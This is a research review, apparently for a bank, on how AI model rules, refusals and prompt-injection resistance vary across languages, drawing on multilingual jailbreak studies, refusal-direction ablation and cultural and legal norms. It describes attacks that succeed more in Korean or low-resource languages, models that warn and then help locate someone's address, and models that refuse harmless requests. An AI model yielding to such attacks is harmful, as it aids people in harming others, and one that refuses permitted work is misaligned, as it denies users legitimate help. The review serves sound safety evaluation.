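In English, removing any block lowered the score. Removing the time-estimates block lowered it by more than that rule alone could explain, since failing one of 22 probes completely would lower the average by only about 0.045. The block must also have helped the model score well on other rules. In Spanish, removing most blocks raised the score, so the rules may have interfered with each other. Results in French and Mandarin were mixed.

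This contrast is weaker than it looks. If Mason compared every removal with the same score for the full prompt, an unusually good English run would make every block look helpful, and an unusually poor Spanish run would make most of them look harmful. English was Haiku's best language and Spanish its worst. When Mason removed blocks in pairs, the average effect was −0.116 in English but only +0.010 in Spanish, which is closer to no effect than to interference. Mason also didn't test whether the difference between the two languages was statistically significant.

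Length was another possible explanation, because the Mandarin prompt had less than half as many characters as the English one. Mason padded the Mandarin prompt with meaningless text to match the English prompt's length, and the models' scores then differed from one another slightly less. However, Haiku's score on the Explore rule fell from 1.00 to 0.28, so filler alone could change a single rule's score about as much as translation did.

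### Turning commands into statements

Mason suggests that commands carry a different social force in each language, and that models have learned these differences from their training text. If so, a statement of fact should work more consistently across languages than a command. To test this, Mason turned the rule about saving code changes into a list that described the to-do tool as "disabled". The variance of the rule's scores across languages fell from 0.157 to 0.029, an 81% drop (p = 0.029). Haiku's score in Mandarin rose from 0 to 1.

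A second version, which put the rule in a compact bracketed block, reduced the variance by 38%, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Gemini scored 0 in every language with every version, which contradicts an earlier passage of the paper that reports a perfect Mandarin score for Gemini on the original rule.

The 81% comes from one rule, and Mason chose a rule whose scores had varied a lot. Its scores would probably have varied less in a second test even without a rewrite. The rewrite also changed the layout, so the list may have helped more than the change from command to statement. The scores of the other 21 rules hardly changed, so a general shift between the two tests is unlikely, but this doesn't show whether the rule would have varied less anyway or which part of the rewrite helped more.

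Mason next rewrote three of about eleven commands in the Spanish prompt. On average, the blocks now seemed to help each other, and three rules that Mason had left unchanged also stopped showing interference. The number of probes with signs of interference fell from seven to four. Five of the original seven had apparently improved, so only two should have remained. At least two other rules must have got worse, unless Mason used a stricter threshold for the count.

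One of the rewrites also changed the meaning by replacing "You must proactively use" a tool with "status: available", which is no longer an instruction. That block showed the largest improvement. The bank could make the same mistake by changing "never give investment advice" to "investment advice: not a service of this bank", which a model might treat as background information.

Some of the scores are also unreliable. Mason ran each probe three times at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical, so the repeats add little information. Mason also gives inconsistent counts of how many of the 22 probes had models grade their own replies, reporting 7 in one place and 18 in another. A model that misreads a Spanish rule may misread it again when it grades itself. No native speaker checked the translations. The tests of how blocks interact used only Haiku.

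Rewriting the rule still takes little effort. Korean notices often use the form Mason recommends, so the bank's rule could read *tuja joeon geumji*, "investment advice prohibited". Swedish has the same form, as in *rökning förbjuden*, "smoking prohibited". Mason tested neither language, so the bank would have to compare the two wordings itself, with customers' questions in Korean and Swedish.

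## Do a model's trained refusals hold in other languages, and why do they weaken?

The model's trained refusals, which the bank usually can't change, should stop the assistant from explaining how to launder money or forge a payslip. They hold fairly well in most widely spoken languages. They are weaker in Korean, especially against users who try to override the model's instructions. Some small open models hardly refuse anything in languages such as Yoruba or Tajik. But a few commercial models refuse harmful requests less often in English than in any other language researchers have tested.

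*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recounts a 2023 study that tested chat models with MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages. Requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw out harmful content as requests in high-resource ones. This happened even when users weren't trying to trick the model, so people who wrote in their own language could get less protection than people who wrote in English.

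That pattern no longer fits every model. Researchers have also begun to distinguish weak refusals from bad translations and from replies that are harmless only because the model didn't understand the question.

### A joint test in ten languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that government AI institutes from eight countries and the European Union ran together. The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime such as money laundering, intellectual property, and attempts to override a model's instructions. They machine-translated these into nine other languages, including Korean but not Swedish, and native speakers checked the translations, which numbered over 6,000.

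Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. People judged whether each reply was safe and relevant, and an LLM judged the replies too. Where the two disagreed, the human verdict was used. Some of the prompts were harmless, so an acceptable reply wasn't always a refusal.

Averaged across languages, one model gave acceptable replies to 85.1% of the prompts and the other to 73.7%, but the published results don't show which model got which score. On both models, every language came within about 10 to 15% of English, so switching models made about as much difference as switching languages. The lag affected Mandarin and Japanese as well as languages with little training text.

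On privacy questions, the models did worse in English than in other languages. The rate of acceptable replies in English was about 8% below the rate in the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other. In English, the models often gave a warning and then helped anyway. For example, when asked how to find someone's home address from an IP address, a model warned that this could be illegal and then outlined some ways to do it.

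Comparing English with the best of nine other languages exaggerates the difference, because one of the nine is likely to come out ahead by chance. The institutes also used only one run per language. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that models are safest in English.

### Attacks that work only in Korean

The models did worst on the test's prompt injections, which are messages that try to make a model ignore its earlier instructions, such as an instruction to keep a password secret. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the two models responded acceptably to only about half of these attacks.

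The Korean reviewers compared the outcome of each attack in the two languages and found 127 cases in which the model had really answered differently. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 of these cases and only in English in the other 29. Such an uneven split would be very unlikely if language made no difference. Each model received 251 attacks, so if the counts cover both models, attacks succeeded about 14 percentage points more often in Korean.

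This may matter more for the bank than the results on crime, because its rule against investment advice is an instruction, and a customer could tell the assistant to forget its instructions. The benchmarks for system prompts mostly covered users who were not trying to break the rule.

The test may overstate the danger, though. The researchers put the instructions and the attack into one message instead of a separate system prompt, which made it less clear which text the model should obey. Grading was also difficult, as the four Korean reviewers often disagreed and some changed their minds when they saw the same reply again. In 19 further cases, an attack seemed to work only in Korean because of how the evaluators judged the replies. Some of these came from overly strict matching, such as not counting "4ever" as equivalent to "F0r3v3r".

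The Cantonese results suggest that the gap depends on the kind of request. Canada's institute tested only privacy and intellectual property in Cantonese, not prompt injections. Replies acceptable only in English were about as common as replies acceptable only in Cantonese.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

If a model refuses 88% of harmful requests in English and 79% in Korean, it may be weaker in Korean generally, or a few requests may have been badly translated. The percentages alone can't distinguish these explanations. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) separate them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that distinguishes hard questions from weak students.

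They ran MultiJail's requests on 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They varied the settings that control how random a model's replies are, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each of ten languages, including Korean, for a total of 1.9 million replies. GPT-5.2 graded the replies as safe or unsafe, and on a sample of 300 it agreed with two human graders 93 to 97% of the time.

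The researchers then fitted this formula to the grades:

P(safe reply) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The four main terms are θ, the model's general robustness; β, how hard the request is to handle safely; γ, the general difficulty of the language; and τ, a gap specific to one request in one language. The term δ adjusts for a particular model being better or worse in a particular language, and α adjusts for how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, γ, τ and δ are zero by definition.

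In this invented example, α is 1 and δ is 0 throughout.

| | English | Korean, ordinary request | Korean, request with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model robustness (θ) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Request hardness (β) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Language difficulty (γ) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap for this request in this language (τ) | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| θ − β − γ − τ | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Chance of a safe reply | 88% | 82% | 27% |

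If one Korean request in 20 had such a gap, the model would reply safely 79% of the time overall. A third of the drop from 88% would come from those requests, even though the overall figure would look like a mild general weakness.

The method needs some requests that are about equally hard in every language to tell γ from τ. The researchers picked 40 of these "anchors" statistically and assumed that most other gaps were small. In simulations where half of the requests had realistic gaps, 27% of the chosen anchors had gaps themselves.

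In the real data, a language's general difficulty never moved the score by more than about 0.7, but gaps for single requests could be far larger. A question about hot-wiring a car had a gap of 6.5 in Korean and over 8 in Swahili and Bengali. Counting gaps in either direction, Korean requests had an average gap of 0.78, the largest of any language except Javanese. So Korean may look ordinary overall while particular requests behave quite differently than in English.

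These gaps seem to be more than noise. When the researchers hid a random fifth of the data and predicted it, the full formula had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.89 without τ. Large gaps were most common for weapons and for physical crimes such as theft, while gaps were smaller for subjects such as discrimination.

Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often giving both safe and unsafe replies to the same request over the ten attempts. Testing each request only once could therefore miss a failure that a user would find by asking again.

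### Models that refuse less in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages. They were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Several configurations share one underlying model, so they are not independent cases. With one configuration per model, 6 of 16 were more vulnerable in English.

Grok shows the reversal most clearly, with unsafe replies to 22% of the requests in English, 15% in Javanese and Swahili, and 12% in Bengali. DeepSeek's reversal matters less in practice, because only about 3% of its replies were unsafe across all languages. OpenAI's models often followed the older pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

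Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with part of XSafety and again found 22 configurations that did worst in English, this time out of 53. But eight OpenAI configurations had replaced eight of the Grok ones. Zhang's team takes this as evidence that the reversal isn't peculiar to Grok on one benchmark. It could equally mean that which models show a reversal depends partly on the choice of requests, especially as XSafety has given odd results with classifiers too.

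Nobody has confirmed why refusals weaken in other languages. MultiJail's requests were translated from English, so they may work best in English. Developers may also have balanced helpfulness and caution differently. The models tested were mostly small, fast versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the exact rates may not apply to the companies' strongest models.

### Why another study found a larger gap

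*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in 79 languages. It reports that when the English reply was safe, the models' average rate of unsafe replies in other languages was between 21.9% and 44.4%. Most of the commercial models in the item response study had failure rates below 12%.

Part of the difference comes from which languages were tested. Apart from English, all of Migone's are low-resource, while MultiJail includes Chinese, Italian and Korean. Even MultiJail's low-resource languages, such as Bengali and Swahili, have tens of millions of speakers and far more text than many of the world's languages. Migone found that the risk was concentrated in certain language families, so MultiJail, with only three low-resource languages, could easily miss the worst cases.

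The scoring also differs. A rate calculated only over requests that got a safe reply in English leaves out every request that failed in English. In the Korean injection test, it would count the 98 attacks that worked only in Korean and ignore the 29 that worked only in English. Such a rate can show how often safe behaviour in English fails to carry over, but not whether a model is less safe in English.

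Chance can also inflate the failure rate in another language among requests the model handled safely in English. Suppose a model gives an unsafe reply 10% of the time in every language, regardless of the request. It would still fail in Tajik on 10% of the requests it handled safely in English, even though the language had no effect.

Translation quality is harder to judge. Migone warns that the differences between language families can't be cleanly separated from the effects of garbled translations, although the variation in these differences between models held up in every check. The choice of models matters too, but the study doesn't establish which of its ten is safest, because nine of them changed rank when Migone calculated the same rate in three different ways.

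The two studies are therefore compatible, because a model can do slightly better in Bengali than in English and still fail often in a language with much less text. The item response study is the better guide for the bank's Korean customers because it includes Korean.

### Replies that are harmless by accident

A model that doesn't understand a harmful request can't help with it, so its reply may count as safe even though the model hasn't refused.

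*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) shows how much poor comprehension can distort a comparison of safety between languages. Its four smaller models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, understood what the user wanted in 99% of cases in English but only 10 to 48% in four lower-resource languages. Their average rate of harmful replies fell from 64% in English to 53% in those languages, which could be mistaken for better safety.

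The researchers sorted the harmless replies by type. In English, 70% were real refusals. In the six other languages, the share ranged from 23 to 61%, and many more replies gave no usable answer. This was less of a problem for the larger open models and the commercial ones, where refusals made up 70 to 91% of harmless replies in every language.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives an example from a version of the Qwen model for African languages. The model gave a dangerous answer to a question in English. When the researchers asked the question in Twi, a language of Ghana, it repeated meaningless phrases. A grader checking only for harm would rate the model as safer in Twi, even though it had not refused.

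A model doesn't always give more harmful replies in languages it understands better. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well, and attacks on it rarely succeeded in any of the three.

Grok could have seemed safer in Bengali than in English because it misunderstood the requests, so Zhang and colleagues checked for this. They had a model label each Grok reply in English and three low-resource languages as genuine or as a sign that Grok hadn't understood the language. Only 2.2% were labelled as misunderstandings, and removing them changed the failure rates by less than one point. The labelling could have missed some misunderstandings, because any reply that engaged with the request counted as genuine,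 even if it was vague or useless. But the researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and replies from configurations that did worst in English, and found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource language. Misunderstanding is therefore probably not the main reason.

A model can also look safe because it refuses too much. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measured this with harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. Attacks on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B almost never succeeded, but the model also refused many of the harmless requests in every language. A bank could not use a model that refuses to explain how money laundering checks work, even if it also reliably refuses to help criminals.

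### Training text, word splitting and translation

The most common explanation for weak refusals is a lack of training text. If a model was trained on little Yoruba text, it may not connect a dangerous request in Yoruba with the English examples it learned to refuse. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages and tested three small open models on them. They translated the replies back into English and used WildGuard to classify whether the model had complied. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model complied with in six of the languages.

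| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Yoruba has by far the highest rates, as the explanation predicts. But Korean comes second for all three models, even though much more text is available in Korean than in Thai. Llama answered almost three times as many harmful requests in Korean as in Thai.

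Meta's choice of languages may partly explain this, because Llama 3.1 officially supports Thai but not Korean. It can't be the full explanation, because Llama doesn't officially support Russian either, yet it answered only 3.8% of the harmful requests in Russian. The amount of text therefore explains the extreme cases better than it explains Korean.

Swedish is missing from this test, the joint test and the item response study. German and Dutch are its closest relatives in the table, and their rates are 1 to 7 points above the English rate. If Swedish behaves like them, refusals in Swedish would be slightly weaker than in English and stronger than in Korean, at least in these models.

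Refusals may also weaken because of how software splits words into pieces, called tokens, before a model processes them. Developers build the list of tokens from large text collections, so a common English word is usually one token, while a word in a rare language may be split into many. This may make the word's meaning harder for the model to recognise. The explanation is plausible, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested it, and the effect is hard to separate from that of a lack of text, because rare languages have both problems.

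A model's refusals can hold much better in one language than in another with the same alphabet. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the same test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, all written in Cyrillic. Qwen2.5 14B answered 25% of the harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Belarusian has more text and resources than the other two, and it is closely related to Russian, which the model handles well.

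A mistranslated test question can lose its criminal meaning, and a grader may then wrongly mark a model down for answering it. Native speakers who checked MultiJail for Zhang and colleagues found that the Bengali version of a question about hot-wiring a car asked how to warm up a car. In both Bengali and Chinese, a request about drugging someone's drink had become a question about drinking it.

The speakers rated all 315 requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found noticeable problems in 11% of the translations. But across the whole dataset, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps. Bad translations seem to explain a few extreme cases but little of the general pattern. No native speaker rated the Korean translations, so it is unclear whether the large Korean gap for hot-wiring comes from the same mistake.

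Even a correct translation can change how threatening a request sounds. The speakers looked at 30 perfectly translated requests with very large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers. That sample is too small to show how common the problem is.

### How refusals work inside the model

A model represents each message as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer before it starts to reply. Researchers can compare these numbers for harmful and harmless messages. The difference between the two averages is called the refusal direction:

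refusal direction = average for harmful messages − average for harmless messages

The model tends to refuse when its internal activations point strongly in this direction. Wang and colleagues calculated the direction from English messages and then removed it while the models answered in other languages. Refusals fell sharply in almost every language. In Yoruba, the share of harmful requests that Gemma answered rose from an already high 57% to 87%. Removing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai messages had much the same effect.

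So these models don't learn a separate way of refusing for each language. Behavioural evidence from the item response study also suggests this, because models that refuse one type of harm generally refuse the others too. This pattern was clear on MultiJail and weaker on XSafety.

If the mechanism is shared, something else must explain why models answer harmful requests in Korean and Yoruba. Wang and colleagues think the weak point is an earlier step, in which the model recognises that a message is harmful. In English, harmful and harmless messages formed clearly separate groups in the models' internal numbers. In other languages the groups were closer together, and the harmful requests that the model answered lay between them.

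To test this, the researchers calculated the average difference between harmful requests that got through and those the model refused. Adding that difference to refused requests made 20 to 70% of them get through, and subtracting it from requests that had got through made the model refuse nearly all of them. This is stronger evidence than the pictures of the groups because it shows that moving a request from one group to the other changes the reply.

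Their measure of how well the groups separate is less convincing, because a low score doesn't reliably predict weak refusals. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a cleaner separation. Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, yet it answered 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German.

In Ivanova's follow-up with Qwen2.5 14B, the scores fit the behaviour better.

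| Language | Harmful requests answered | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.17 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.09 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.07 |

The follow-up also suggests that the shared mechanism has limits. Strengthening the English refusal direction cut harmful answers in Belarusian from about 25% to 1%. But with the same change, the model still answered more than 40% of the harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik.

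Directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik messages were of little use, even in those two languages. Removing the Bashkir direction should have made the model answer more harmful requests in Bashkir, but it answered fewer. One reason may be that the model refuses so rarely in these languages that there is hardly any refusal to measure.

The signal also seems to peak in different layers in different languages. Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30 of the model. The Bashkir signal resembled the English one most closely at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at around layers 20 to 25. So the model may represent a Bashkir request as harmful, but in layers where this does less to trigger a refusal. This is one small study of one model. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of any of the three languages tested, checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi,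 and had least confidence in the Bashkir ones.

Larger models may share less between languages than smaller ones. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, examined how Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models of different sizes work out answers to multiple-choice questions. The smaller models did most of the intermediate work in a form close to English, whatever the language of the question. The larger ones moved towards the language of the question. They were more accurate overall, but for their size they were not much more consistent across languages. Lim and colleagues didn't test refusals, so we don't know whether a larger model's refusals also depend more on the language of the request.

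## Do countries differ on what is inappropriate or off topic?

Countries differ on what is inappropriate, but people within one country differ far more. When people from several countries rate the same English posts, nationality explains only a small part of their disagreement. Laws differ more sharply between countries, so a request that is legal in one can be illegal in another. Researchers have tested some Korean norms, but the main cross-country studies leave out Sweden. There is little evidence on whether countries disagree about what is off topic.

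### The same English posts in five countries

Most multilingual tests change the language and the country together, so a gap between English and Korean results could come from either. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, kept the language fixed by asking people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States whether each of 1,580 English posts was hate speech. An existing, mostly American collection supplied 980 of the posts. The researchers found the other 600 on Reddit and YouTube, using insults that residents of the other four countries had suggested. All raters first read the same definition and examples. Five people per country judged each post, and the majority's answer became that country's verdict.

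All five countries agreed on whether a post was hate speech for only 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. One post complained that Malays in Singapore had a "holier than thou" attitude. Raters in Australia and Britain judged it to be hate speech, but raters in Singapore did not.

Small groups of raters would disagree on some posts even if they all came from one country, so the researchers repeatedly drew random groups of five from all the raters and compared their verdicts. The national groups agreed less often than these mixed groups, by 2.58 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be chance. But with 1,580 posts, one standard deviation is at most about one percentage point. Nationality therefore lowered the average agreement by no more than about three points, and by about seven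 for Singapore and South Africa.

Some of the differences between countries may not be due to nationality. The researchers recruited raters through one service in Singapore, another in the United States and a third in the other three countries, and the verdicts from Singapore differed most from the rest. Verdicts also varied with the raters' race, gender and education.

### Differences between individuals

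Lee and colleagues had no Korean or Swedish raters. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) is a larger study that included Korea. Its 4,309 participants, in 21 countries, rated English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions, and ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions.

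With so many ratings, even small differences can be statistically significant. Differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variation in scores, while country explained 2.9% and region 0.7%. Knowing that a customer is Korean therefore does little to help predict whether a particular comment would offend her.

Half of the participants received a definition of "extremely offensive", which covered profanity and hurtful insults aimed at a person or group. The other half used their own judgement. The statistic that measures differences between regions was about a fifth lower in the group with the definition. A precise rule may therefore reduce the differences between countries, but it doesn't remove them.

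The participants also filled in a questionnaire about their moral values. Those who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm rated the comments as more offensive. A country's average level of this concern had no significant effect on the ratings, which also suggests that individual values matter more than nationality.

The study is weaker evidence about Korea, because it recruited fewer than 100 Koreans. All participants were fluent in English and judged English comments, so the results don't show how Koreans would react to insults in Korean. Half of the comments were ones that earlier raters tended to disagree about, which makes disagreement look more common than it would be in ordinary messages.

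Language may also have affected the scores. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes the same data in more detail. It reports that participants in North America said they didn't understand a comment 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the region that includes China. North Americans are unlikely to understand English less well, so some of the other participants may have guessed.

Raters from the same country can also appear strict in one study and lenient in another. Chinese participants gave the lowest offensiveness scores in Davani and colleagues' study. But in *Multi3Hate* (2024), which asked people in five countries to rate memes, Chinese raters labelled about 63% as hate speech, compared with 51% for Americans. The Chinese group in the first study also had an unusual age mix, with more than two thirds aged between 30 and 50. One such study is not enough to justify a stricter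 or looser filter for a whole country.

### Differences in law

Suppose a customer wants help writing a public review that names the adviser who lost her savings. A rule written in the United States might ban only false accusations, because truth is normally a defence against defamation claims there. But under Article 307 of South Korea's Criminal Act, as it stood in 2025, a true public statement that damaged someone's reputation could be punished with up to two years in prison. Article 310 exempts true statements made solely in the public interest.

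Truth isn't a complete defence in Sweden either, because under Chapter 5 of the Swedish Criminal Code the speaker must also show that making the statement was justifiable. On this point Korea and Sweden are closer to each other than to the United States, so the American rule could be too loose in both.

Swedish law also limits some speech that the US constitution generally protects. Chapter 16, section 8 of the Criminal Code makes it a crime to spread statements that threaten a group or express contempt for it because of, for example, its ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. A rule written in English that allows "any lawful opinion" therefore permits less in Sweden than in the United States.

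Other legal differences involve requests that look harmless. Chapter 7 of Sweden's Alcohol Act requires "particular moderation" in marketing alcohol to consumers and forbids advertisements that urge people to drink. A restaurant's assistant could break this rule by writing "Come and try our new beer tonight!" A classifier trained to detect violence and hate would be unlikely to flag the sentence.

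Copyright caused a similar problem in the joint test by government AI institutes. One prompt, meant to test whether models would assist with a copyright violation, asked for help with T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out in Vij and colleagues that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, 50 years after the year of Eliot's death. A helpful answer was therefore not a violation there. In Sweden and South Korea, copyright now generally lasts 70 years after the author's death, so the same answer could be a violation until the end of 2035.

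The Canadian team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the replies by Canadian law, so the language of the conversation didn't show which law applied. The Korean reviewers found a prompt on which one model's answer followed Korean law and the other's did not. A bank would have to tell its assistant which country's rules to use, especially for customers such as a foreign resident in Seoul who writes in English.

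### Korean manners and speech levels

Korean speakers choose verb endings partly based on who they are talking to. A bank employee would normally use polite endings with a customer, and casual ones could sound rude even if the information were correct. An English rule that consists only of "be friendly" doesn't specify which endings the assistant should use.

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that includes both styles. Its 6,448 prompts cover six Asian countries, and each pairs a short text with a picture. Raters judge separately whether a model's reply is safe and whether it is culturally appropriate. For example, recommending a clock as a gift is safe but inappropriate in Chinese-speaking cultures, where the phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for attending a funeral.

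The Korean part has 300 situations, each written in English, polite Korean and casual Korean, so researchers can change the level of politeness while keeping the country, language and situation the same. The researchers also rewrote 150 prompts using Korean vocabulary and realistic social settings.

Korean raters agreed almost perfectly about replies to the English prompts, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). For replies to the Korean prompts, alpha was only about 0.5. Appropriateness may be harder to judge in Korean, but the gap could also come from using different raters. A vendor recruited the raters for the English prompts, while nine of the project's own researchers, most of them graduate students, rated replies to the Korean ones.

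*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models point out a local sensitivity without a hint. For example, a Korean user might ask for help planning an event and mention in passing that the name tags will be in red ink, which many Koreans associate with death. The researchers wrote 100 such scenarios for each of ten countries, in that country's main language, and native speakers chose the final versions. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which models pointed out the problem.

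| Model | United States | South Korea | Germany | Average of ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 | 89 | 71 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87 | 88 | 71 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85 | 75 | 67 | 64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25 | 11 | 16 | 12 |
| Average of ten models | 70 | 60 | 52 | 50 |

Korea has the second-highest average after the United States, and the two best models did about equally well in both countries. So models don't always miss norms from outside the English-speaking world.

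Models often know a custom but fail to apply it. When the researchers asked short, direct questions about the same customs, the models recognised the problem in 83.2% of cases, compared with 49.9% when the problem was a detail in a longer request. So the bank can't assume that its assistant will follow a Korean custom just because the assistant can explain it when asked.

Choosing a model built for the local market may not help. Most of the 27 national models in the study detected fewer than 15% of the problems in their own country.

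The results don't separate knowledge of a country from skill in its language, because each country appears with only one language. When Choi and colleagues changed the language of the prompts, models detected more problems in English than in the non-European languages, but fewer than in the other European languages. Some of the Korean failures may therefore come from weaker Korean rather than ignorance of Korean customs.

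Neither test includes Sweden, so there are no comparable figures for Swedish manners. The German results are a poor substitute, because a similar language doesn't imply similar customs.

### Polite refusals

Local manners can also affect how a model refuses a request. Vij and colleagues report that models avoided direct refusals in Korean, Japanese, French and Farsi, and they suggest that a blunt refusal would seem impolite in those cultures. In Farsi, the models often explained the problem before declining, or offered a legal alternative without saying they would not help.

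Refusals like these are easy to miscount. The LLM judge in the joint test usually missed a Farsi refusal unless it came at the start of the reply. In one set of 400 Japanese replies, people counted 152 refusals by one model and 224 by the other, but the judge found only 67 and 150. The judge rated the refusals it missed as acceptable, so its mistakes lowered the measured refusal rate without making the models look less safe.

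A Korean bank employee might decline a request by saying *eoryeoul geot gatseumnida*, "it seems that would be difficult". Customers would normally understand this as a no. If the bank tested its assistant by searching the replies for a translation of "I can't", it would miss refusals like this and wrongly conclude that its rule about declining requests was failing in Korean.

The evidence that politeness causes the indirect refusals is weak. At least one French refusal in the joint test begins with a plain "I can't". The main Korean example is a reply to a complaint that trademark law favours big companies, which didn't call for a refusal. Models may also be vaguer in languages they handle less well.

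An indirect answer can also be weaker in substance. When a prompt suggested denying girls an education, the English reply strongly condemned the idea, while the Farsi reply disagreed only gently, saying girls could benefit from education. The reviewer accepted the Farsi reply under the test's guidelines but warned that such replies could reinforce sexist beliefs.

### Rules taken from national AI regulations

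BabelSafe, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, tests classifiers on local rules instead of local opinions. It draws on 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines covering 13 language settings, including Korean but not Swedish. GPT-5 extracted rules from each document and sorted them into categories. Other prompts then turned the rules into requests that either broke or followed them. In the harder version, the rule-breaking requests look like routine professional or official inquiries.

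South Korea's AI Basic Act produced 20 rules on subjects such as telling users they are dealing with AI, managing risks and keeping information confidential. The rules concern the duties of AI providers more than insults or manners. A request to hide a required AI label could break such a rule without being hateful or violent.

The table gives F1 scores, averaged across languages, for some of the classifiers.

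| Classifier | Received the local rule | Direct requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | No | 2 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | No | 50 | 6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | No | 61 | 8 |
| PolyGuard | No | 71 | 34 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | No | 48 | 47 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Yes | 85 | 84 |
| BabelGuard-7B | Yes | 97 | 90 |

On disguised requests, none of the ten existing classifiers that worked without the rule scored above 47. The highest scorer, the small Llama Guard, flagged 47% of the violations but also 45% of the harmless requests, so it was barely better than guessing. The other nine flagged at most 10% of the harmless requests, but caught no more than 21% of the violations.

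The comparison is unequal because gpt-oss-safeguard was given the rule it had to apply and the fixed-category classifiers were not. Llama Guard scored low partly because its list of harms differs from the regulations. Its score doesn't show that it would miss a threat or a slur in Korean.

BabelGuard's score on disguised requests involving rules it had not trained on rose from 69 to 82 when it received the relevant rule. This gives a rough idea of how much the rule text helps. The 13-point gain is much smaller than the 50-point gap between PolyGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. But BabelGuard had already trained on other rules from the same regulations, so the text probably helped it less than it would help PolyGuard. Zhao and colleagues didn't report how gpt-oss-safeguard did without the rule.

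The paper reports separate scores for each language only for BabelGuard-7B, which did almost equally well on disguised requests in English and Korean. OpenAI's moderation tool caught fewer than 0.5% of the disguised violations overall, which is low enough to show that it failed in English too. If the 13 language settings are of similar size, it can't have caught more than about 7% in English, even if every success was in that language. It therefore failed mainly because of the kind of rule, and handling Korean better would not have solved the problem.

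BabelSafe also exaggerates some of the differences between countries. The Dutch and Italian rules both come from the European Union's AI Act, yet GPT-5 sorted the Dutch rules into 10 categories and the Italian rules into 13. The Act also applies in Sweden, so the Dutch or German rules are probably the closest available to a Swedish set.

Even when native speakers had the relevant written rule to apply, they didn't always agree with the benchmark's labels. They checked a sample of the disguised requests, and 80.5% of their individual judgements matched the labels in Korean and 84.5% in English.

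### What counts as off topic

*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) defines a message as off topic if it is irrelevant to the domain or scope set by the system prompt. For the paper, a language model wrote system prompts, each with some on-topic and some off-topic messages. By this definition, whether a question about mortgages is off topic depends on the assistant's job, not the user's nationality.

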